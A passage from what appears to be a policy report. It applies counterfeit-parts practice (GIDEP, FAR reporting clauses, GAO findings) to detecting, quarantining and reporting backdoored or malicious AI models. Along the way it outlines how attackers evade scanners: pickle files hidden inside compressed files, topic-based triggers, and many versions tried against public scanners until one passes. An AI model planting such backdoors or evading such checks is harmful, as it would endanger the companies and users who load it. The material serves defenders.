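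In the GGUF example, an alarm still raises the chance that a model is malicious from about 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 500. At the risky source, a pass lowers that chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 980. How to respond depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A buyer with 20 similar models to choose from can drop a flagged one and lose almost nothing, but a hub that removed every flagged model would delete thousands of benign ones. If someone can check an alarm easily, for instance by reading the line of code that caused it, they should do that first.

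### When to multiply results

The strength of a test result is the ratio of two probabilities:

ratio = chance of this result from a malicious model / chance of this result from a clean model

For the test above, an alarm has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. At the risky source, the odds that a model is malicious start at 1 to 99, and the alarm raises them to 90 to 99, a probability of 48 percent. If a second test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the buyer can multiply the odds by 90 again to get 8,100 to 99, or about 99 percent. Adding the logarithms of the ratios gives the same answer, so a points system like the Navy's could use those logarithms as its points.

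Multiplying is valid only if the tests make their mistakes independently. A false alarm from one test on a clean model must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and a miss by one test on a malicious model must not make a miss by the other more likely. If the second scanner only checks the same list of dangerous functions as the first, its alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 48 percent.

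This assumption fails badly in Ali and Case's results. ModelScan and PickleScan each flagged 16 of 252 harmless files. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on about one file, but they flagged the same 16. A buyer who rejected only files flagged by both scanners would therefore have avoided none of these false alarms. ModelScan's alarms came from getattr, which many harmless models use.

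Different scanners can also miss the same attacks. Ali and Case tested four scanners on 29 published ways of disguising malicious code. All four missed the same five, which hid a pickle file inside a compressed file, so passing all four scanners is no better evidence that such a file is safe than passing one.

ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, instead runs the model in a separate process and records its system calls, so the compression made no difference and it detected all 29. It also flagged none of the 252 harmless files. But it missed 37 of 84 malicious ones, mainly because their code did nothing harmful when it ran, and sometimes because the code needed Windows or missing software. Tools that read files and tools that run them fail for different reasons, so using one of each is more useful than using two of the same kind.

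The same reasoning applies to backdoors in the weights. Two scanners that look for a repeated phrase both miss backdoors triggered by a topic, so comparing the weights with the base model's adds more information than running a second scanner.

A buyer can measure the overlap by running both tests on the same set of clean and trojaned models and treating each pair of results as a single result. Electronics companies already run similar trials. GAO describes a defence contractor that sent samples of defective parts to its own and independent laboratories, then let each laboratory compare its results with the others'.

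If a buyer rejects every model that fails even one test, each added test increases the share of clean models wrongly rejected. With ten independent tests that each wrongly flag 1 percent of clean models, nearly 10 percent of clean models will fail at least one.

### Identical copies and attackers who test first

Opening a chip usually destroys it, so a laboratory can open only a sample from each lot. Model files with the same hash are identical, so one thorough inspection covers every copy. An inspector can also run destructive tests on a copy, such as retraining it, overwriting its weights or running any malware it contains, and still have the original.

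This is a strong reason for buyers to share the work. An inspection that costs $50,000 may be too expensive for one company, but 1,000 companies sharing it would pay only $50 each. KIberblick could identify the malicious copy on Ollama from its hash because Düzgün had already analysed the same file.

Sharing the hashes of approved files works better than sharing the hashes of rejected ones, because an attacker can change one byte of a rejected file to give it a new hash. A list of known bad files will then miss it, but a company that loads only approved hashes will still refuse it. The company does have to trust whoever inspected the files and know which tests they ran.

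Attackers also benefit from being able to make many versions of a model easily. Ali and Case assume that an attacker will try a malicious model against public scanners before publishing it. Suppose a scanner catches 90 percent of attacks, and each version of an attack has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through. If the attacker makes 22 versions, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one passes. The attacker then publishes only a version that passed, so the scanner's 90 percent detection rate offers little protection.

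Counterfeiters also practice defeating tests, as the coating that resisted acetone shows, but they need materials and equipment for each attempt, while an attacker with a model needs only a computer.

Buyers should therefore keep some of their tests private, such as their own prompts or a classifier trained on their own models, but outsiders can't check how well a private test works. Comparing a template with the maker's original doesn't need to be secret, because the comparison will reveal any change, however many versions the attacker tries.

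### A worked decision

In this invented example, a freight company wants a model to summarise customers' emails. An employee finds freightsum-8b, a volunteer's fine-tune of a base model called Alder 8B. The company is considering two uses:

- **Summaries:** The model summarises emails for a clerk, who also sees the originals. The company estimates that a backdoor would cost it $50,000.
- **Agent:** The model has a command line on the booking servers. A backdoor there could cost $5 million.

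The company could instead fine-tune Alder 8B itself for $8,000. It should use the volunteer's model only if the expected loss from a backdoor is less than that:

highest acceptable chance of a backdoor = cost of the alternative / damage from a backdoor

This gives a limit of 16 percent for summaries (8,000 / 50,000) and 0.16 percent for the agent (8,000 / 5,000,000).

The volunteer has no known identity outside the hub, which puts the model near the bottom of the source ranking. The company starts by assuming that 1 in 100 such models has a backdoor. This is a guess, so the company will need to check how much the decision depends on it.

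**Files.** The company downloads one exact revision to an isolated machine and records the hashes. The weights are in safetensors format, there is no Python code, and the configuration matches Alder 8B's. The chat template has one extra line asking for short answers, so the company restores the original template.

The company doesn't score this step. If the template had told the model to download and run a program, the company would have rejected the model regardless of the other test results. The company also can't skip the file checks for the less risky use, because malicious code in the files could attack its computers even if the model only wrote summaries.

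**Weights.** The company tested its private classifier on 20 trojaned and 20 clean fine-tunes of Alder 8B. The classifier flagged 16 of the trojaned models and 3 of the clean ones. It also flags freightsum-8b, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.15 = 5.3. The odds that freightsum-8b is trojaned rise from 1:99 to 5.3:99, a probability of about 5 percent.

Five percent is below the 16 percent limit, so the company accepts the flagged model for summaries and does no more tests for that use. The expected loss from accepting it is about $2,500, compared with $8,000 for the alternative. For the agent, 5 percent is far too high.

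**Trigger search and trial with tools.** Before giving up on the agent, the company runs a trigger scanner on the model and tries it in an isolated copy of the booking system with fake passwords. The model passes both tests. In the company's earlier trials, the scanner missed 8 of the 20 trojaned models and the tool trial missed 14. Seven trojaned models passed both tests, whereas between five and six would have passed if the misses were independent. Eighteen of the 20 clean models also passed both. The company therefore treats the two passes as one result, with a ratio of 0.35 / 0.90 = 0.39.

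**Verdict.** The final odds are:

1/99 × 5.3 × 0.39 = 0.021

The chance of a backdoor is therefore about 2 percent, roughly 13 times the limit for the agent. The company rejects freightsum-8b for that use and pays to do its own fine-tuning of Alder 8B.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the other two tests' mistakes. Forty trial models are too few to confirm this or to measure the error rates well. With 3 false alarms from 20 clean models, the classifier's real false positive rate could be from about 3 to 38 percent. Even at 38 percent, the chance of a backdoor would be 0.8 percent, still too high for the agent. Starting from a guess of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 would give 0.2 percent, which wouldn't change the decision either.

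If the classifier had passed the model, the decision would have been much less secure. The chance that the model was compromised would have been about 0.09 percent, just within the limit, but a starting guess of 1 in 50 would have put it over. A result that depends so heavily on a guess is a poor reason to give a model from an unknown source command-line access.

The company records the accepted file's hash, the tests it ran, the kinds of trigger those tests could have missed and the one use it has approved. If a manager later wants the summariser to update bookings by itself, the company will have to estimate the possible damage again and may need to run more tests.

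## Quarantining and reporting a suspect model or dataset

A company that finds a suspect model has to stop using it, preserve it for investigators and warn others who have it. US defence contractors have rules for doing this with suspect parts. The quarantine rules transfer to AI with a few changes, but AI has no equivalent of GIDEP, the database for sharing reports of bad parts. GIDEP's history shows that even a mandatory reporting database may not produce many reports.

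### Why suspect parts don't go back to the seller

The US government usually lets a contractor correct or replace goods that are merely faulty, but under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), an agency can order the contractor to keep suspected counterfeits as evidence. A standard contract clause, *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024), requires the contractor to keep them until a government contracting officer decides what to do with them. The defence clause on detecting counterfeits also forbids contractors to return suspect electronic parts to the seller until someone has shown that they are authentic.

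Without these rules, many buyers would probably send the parts back for a refund. The seller could then resell them, investigators would lose the evidence, and a dishonest seller would learn which test caught the fakes.

A report sent only to the uploader of a suspect model may reach an attacker, who can then change the file and publish it again from a new account. A genuine publisher whose account was stolen needs to know, but the report should go through a separate channel, such as the contact details on the publisher's own website. Researchers should also avoid uploading a suspect model to a public hub for others to study, since this puts it back into circulation.

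Deleting a malicious repository stops new downloads from that address, but it may also remove the files and version history that other users need. In the Mir2k case, the models' templates became malicious only on 26 November, so a user who knew just the repository's name couldn't tell whether their copy contained the trigger. It would be better for the hub to block downloads, keep the files for investigators and leave a public notice with the hash and dates of every bad version. It should also prevent anyone else from registering the account name.

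### How to quarantine a model

A suspect chip can sit in a locked cabinet, but a model may have copies in caches, backups and ready-made software bundles across a company. A quarantine has to cover them all:

1. **Stop every copy.** Block the file's hash in the company's model store and take running copies out of service. If the model came with code that may have run, disconnect the computer from the network and save its memory and logs before switching it off. From a different computer, replace every password and key that the code could have reached.
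2. **Keep the original files.** Store them encrypted and read-only, with their hashes, the download date, the exact revision and a copy of the hub page. A converted or cleaned version can't replace the original as evidence.
3. **Record how to reproduce the behaviour.** Save the prompt, the answer, the system prompt, the software versions and the settings. Record the date and the tools that the model could use as well, because either could be part of the trigger.
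4. **Trace everything made from it.** Suspend those products too until someone has tested them.
5. **Put one person in charge of release.** If the alarm turns out to be false, that person records why before anyone uses the model again.

Tracing is the hardest of these steps because a hash finds only exact copies. In a hypothetical case, a supplier searches for a suspect base model's hash and finds it on three servers. The supplier's bill of materials also lists two fine-tunes of the model, a 4-bit version of each, and an adapter, which the search missed because their hashes differ. The supplier also trained another model on a dataset containing 20,000 answers written by the base model. That model belongs in quarantine too, because it may have picked up the base model's traits from those answers even if they look harmless, an effect called subliminal learning.

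A company that suspects a dataset should keep the copy it trained on, because a new download may differ. Removing the poisoned examples makes the dataset safer for future use but doesn't fix models already trained on them.

### From shared test results to a reporting duty

According to the Defense Standardization Program, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) began in 1959, when the Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to exchange data so that they wouldn't spend money repeating one another's tests of the same parts. Olness (2024), *Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, dates its first alerts to 1965–66, when NASA and Canada joined. It became GIDEP in 1970, and by October 2024 it had more than 5,000 member organisations and 250,000 documents. The Defense Standardization Program's *Government-Industry Data Exchange Program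 (GIDEP)* puts the total savings at more than $2.1 billion, as reported by participants.

Section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2012 required defence contractors to report suspect counterfeit electronic parts to the government and GIDEP within 60 days. It also protected them from civil lawsuits over a report if they had made a reasonable effort to check the facts. The Senate approved the measure on 29 November 2011, three weeks after its hearing on counterfeit parts, and President Obama signed it on 31 December, according to a legislative history compiled by ERAI, a company that runs a private database of suspect parts. The Defense Department applied the reporting requirement to its own agencies in 2013 and to contractors in 2014.

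In December 2019, a new clause, FAR 52.246-26, extended reporting to other federal agencies' contractors. It requires contractors to keep suspect items and notify the contracting officer and GIDEP within 60 days. It also covers serious defects in widely used items, even when nobody suspects a fake. Contractors must check GIDEP's existing reports as part of their quality control. They must not report an item under criminal investigation unless the investigators approve. The protection from lawsuits covers only reports about electronic parts under defence contracts.

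The clause remains in force. *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2026), the regulation on when officials use it, still appeared in the FAR edition of 13 March 2026. The rewritten rules on quality, which DoD's *Class Deviation* (2026) put into effect for defence purchases in February, keep the same clause number and the same 60 days. The wording could still change because the government has not completed formal rulemaking. Part 46, which covers quality, is in neither the list of the first proposed rules in Government Executive (2026) nor the September list in Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). Wiley expected the remaining proposals before the end of 2026.

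A contractor that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model probably has no duty to report it under this clause. Officials can't include the clause when they buy commercial products through the usual commercial procedures. The reporting duty also applies only to items the contractor "purchased", and most models on hubs are free. A backdoor in a maker's own release would also fall outside the definition of a counterfeit, as it would under the defence clause.

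### What GAO found in 2016

GIDEP received 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, but GAO found that they came from a small part of the defence supply chain. Five companies filed 225 of them. Government agencies filed only 43. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies most of the military's repair parts, filed nine, and the Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed none.

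The agency's low number doesn't mean it found few suspect parts. GAO found 268 entries labelled as suspect counterfeits in another Defense Department database, which records problems with products and suppliers. Only 10 had clearly reached GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency was responsible for deciding whether to report 148 of the 268, and GAO could match just one of those to a GIDEP report from the agency. Some of the other suspicions may have quickly proved wrong, but defence officials acknowledged that at least some of the missing entries should have been in GIDEP.

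Part of the reason was that organisations disagreed about how much evidence a report needed. One contractor reported a part as soon as it saw any sign that the part was fake, and the Navy, using its points system, could generally meet the 60-day limit. The Defense Logistics Agency first reported such parts only as "nonconforming", a label that also covers innocent defects. It called them counterfeit only after a criminal investigation, which could take five to seven years. One of its officials knew that agency policy required reporting suspect parts but disagreed, believing that GIDEP should contain only confirmed cases.

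Many of the reports that did arrive were hard to use. Almost half left out the supplier's name, which contractors said they often needed to find the parts in their own stock. Some of these were filed during an amnesty in late 2010, when GIDEP briefly let people report without naming a supplier. Reporting rose, mostly among distributors that filed few reports afterwards. Another report named the distributor that sold some counterfeit parts but not the banned subcontractor that supplied them, so readers couldn't check whether other distributors had bought from that subcontractor.

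Companies also couldn't read 29 of the 43 government reports, which were open only to government users, although industry accounted for 96 percent of all downloads of suspect counterfeit reports. The department had no guidance on when to restrict access.

ERAI received more than 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeit parts over the same five years, over seven times as many as GIDEP. Both ERAI and government officials attributed the difference largely to anonymity. This is plausible because some contractors told GAO they feared supplier lawsuits despite the legal protection. But the two databases aren't directly comparable, because ERAI also covers the commercial electronics market, and GAO did not check the reliability of ERAI's data.

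### Changes since 2016

GAO has closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. According to GAO, a Defense Department instruction from August 2022 addressed three of them. It assigns responsibility for overseeing reports, refers readers to standards for deciding when an item is suspect, and explains when to restrict access. The department addressed the fourth in 2016 by giving contractors more detail on how it would assess their systems for avoiding counterfeits.

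These changes put rules in place, but they haven't clearly led to more reports. A chart in Olness's presentation seems to show no more than 45 reports of suspect counterfeits in any year from 2019 to mid-2024, compared with an average of 105 a year in the period GAO studied. Some of the drop could be due to better purchasing, since by 2016 agencies and contractors were already telling GAO that they found fewer counterfeits because they chose their distributors more carefully. The number of reports alone can't show whether there are fewer counterfeits or whether people are reporting fewer of those they find.

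Until November 2023, GIDEP members had to email their reports, and the system ran on software that its maker no longer supported. Members can now report online. They can also upload a product's full parts list, which GIDEP compares with its database every day, so they don't have to read every new report.

### Where to report a trojaned model

Reporting a model to the hub is usually the quickest way to stop new downloads. The hub can also use the file's hash to look for identical copies under other names. But removing the model doesn't warn the people who already have it, many of whom may have downloaded it without an account. A backdoor in the weights is harder to report than a malicious script, because the hub's staff can't confirm it by reading a file. The report should include the trigger, the settings and a clean model for comparison.

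The CVE system gives publicly known security flaws a number, such as CVE-2026-4372 for the configuration flaw in Transformers. Many companies use software that checks their systems against these numbers. A CVE record normally identifies a product by maker, name and version. It can name an exact revision, but it doesn't have to include a file's hash. Deliberate sabotage has been given a number before. CVE-2024-3094 covers malicious code that someone secretly added to the compression software XZ Utils. It is less clear how the system would treat behaviour trained into a model's weights, or a fake model from a throwaway account with no maker to fix it.

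MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes poisoned data and backdoored models. In October 2024, MITRE added a scheme that collects reports of AI incidents and shares anonymised versions with participating organisations. This should help defenders learn about new methods, but an anonymised description does little to help a company check whether it has the same file.

The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2025, describes what companies can voluntarily tell CISA and its industry partners about AI incidents and flaws. A report can include technical details such as hashes, and CISA can use it to warn others. The playbook relies partly on legal protections from a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. That law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily, so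 a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

The AI Incident Database collects public accounts, many of them news stories, of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. It is useful for studying past failures but isn't designed for checking files. A backdoor that a buyer found before using the model might not qualify as an incident.

| Channel | Identifies the file by hash | Reaches people who already have it | Covers backdoors in weights |
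|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the hub | The hub can, but a removal notice may not | Generally not | Yes, if the hub can confirm it |
| CVE | Not required | Yes, if they track the model as a product | Unclear |
| MITRE ATLAS incident sharing | Not its main purpose | Participating organisations only | Yes |
| CISA's playbook | Possible | Partners, and others if CISA issues a warning | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | No | Only if they search it | Mainly after harm or a near miss |

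Recent laws add some reporting duties, mostly for the companies that make the largest models. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Under the California law, unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or injury.

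The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could affect more companies. From 11 September 2026, it requires makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and tell affected users. A trojaned model inside a product could plausibly count as such a flaw once someone uses the backdoor. But if a company downloads a model, finds a backdoor and decides not to use the model, none of these three laws clearly requires it to tell anyone.

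### A reporting system for models

GAO found that almost half the reports lacked a supplier's name, which suggests that a model report should be considered incomplete without the file's hash, its revision and the account that published it. An attacker can easily change the hash of the whole file, so the report should also list a separate hash for each table of weights. Those hashes would still match if someone put the same weights in a new file. Fine-tuning or compression can change them too, so the report should name the model's known parents and descendants.

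The Defense Logistics Agency's wait of up to seven years is a good argument for publishing suspicions in stages, as some defence officials also suggested to GAO. A first report could mean that one company has specific evidence, a second that someone else has reproduced the result, and a third that investigators have found a working trigger or malicious code. The first report should come much sooner than GIDEP's 60 days, since the Mir2k account went from its first upload to a working attack in four days.

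Only 10 of the 268 suspect entries clearly reached GIDEP, apparently because someone had to decide to pass each one on. A model hub or company could avoid this by automatically sending every suspicion above an agreed threshold to the shared database, unless a named person records a reason not to. Someone outside the team should regularly compare the team's own records with those in the shared database. Nobody at the Defense Department was doing this when the Defense Logistics Agency filed its nine reports.

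ERAI's larger number of reports supports letting people report anonymously. Anonymity also makes it easier to smear a competitor, but this is less of a problem for models than for parts because a second laboratory can download a file with the same hash and repeat the test. Readers then don't have to trust the accuser. The database's staff could know the accuser's name without publishing it.

The restricted government reports suggest a different compromise. The staff could publish a suspect model's hash immediately but withhold its trigger while people remove the model, because an attacker could use the trigger, but not the hash, against them. Companies could then submit their bills of materials for daily comparison with the published hashes, much as GIDEP's members do with their parts.

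### Arguments against mandatory reporting

GIDEP's record is some of the best evidence against relying on a legal duty to report. The Defense Logistics Agency was required to report suspect parts to GIDEP and mostly didn't, while ERAI, a private service, received thousands of reports. A duty without checks or penalties may achieve little, and one with severe penalties could discourage companies from looking for backdoors they would then have to report.

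False alarms are a bigger problem for models. A scanner with a 1 percent false positive rate, run only on Hugging Face's GGUF repositories, would raise more than four times as many false alarms as the number of reports GIDEP received in five years. GIDEP's staff review every report, and GAO had already heard doubts about whether they could handle a large increase. Publicly reporting models whenever a scanner flags them would also harm publishers of harmless models.

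Reporting rules can also drive away good suppliers. Contractors told GAO that some low-risk commercial companies might stop selling to the government because the cost of complying with anti-counterfeiting rules outweighed their sales. Volunteers who publish models for free have even less reason to accept paperwork or legal risk.

Some officials also worried that an early report could tip off a suspect and spoil a criminal investigation. But criminal investigators told GAO that they rarely needed to delay a report, and that warning people came first if a part threatened health or safety.

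These objections are strong reasons not to require a report for every scanner alarm, but they are much weaker once somebody has found malicious code or a working trigger. A reasonable law could require hubs and companies that sell AI products to report those cases within a few days, and protect anyone who reports in good faith. It could leave reporting optional for volunteers and for unconfirmed suspicions.
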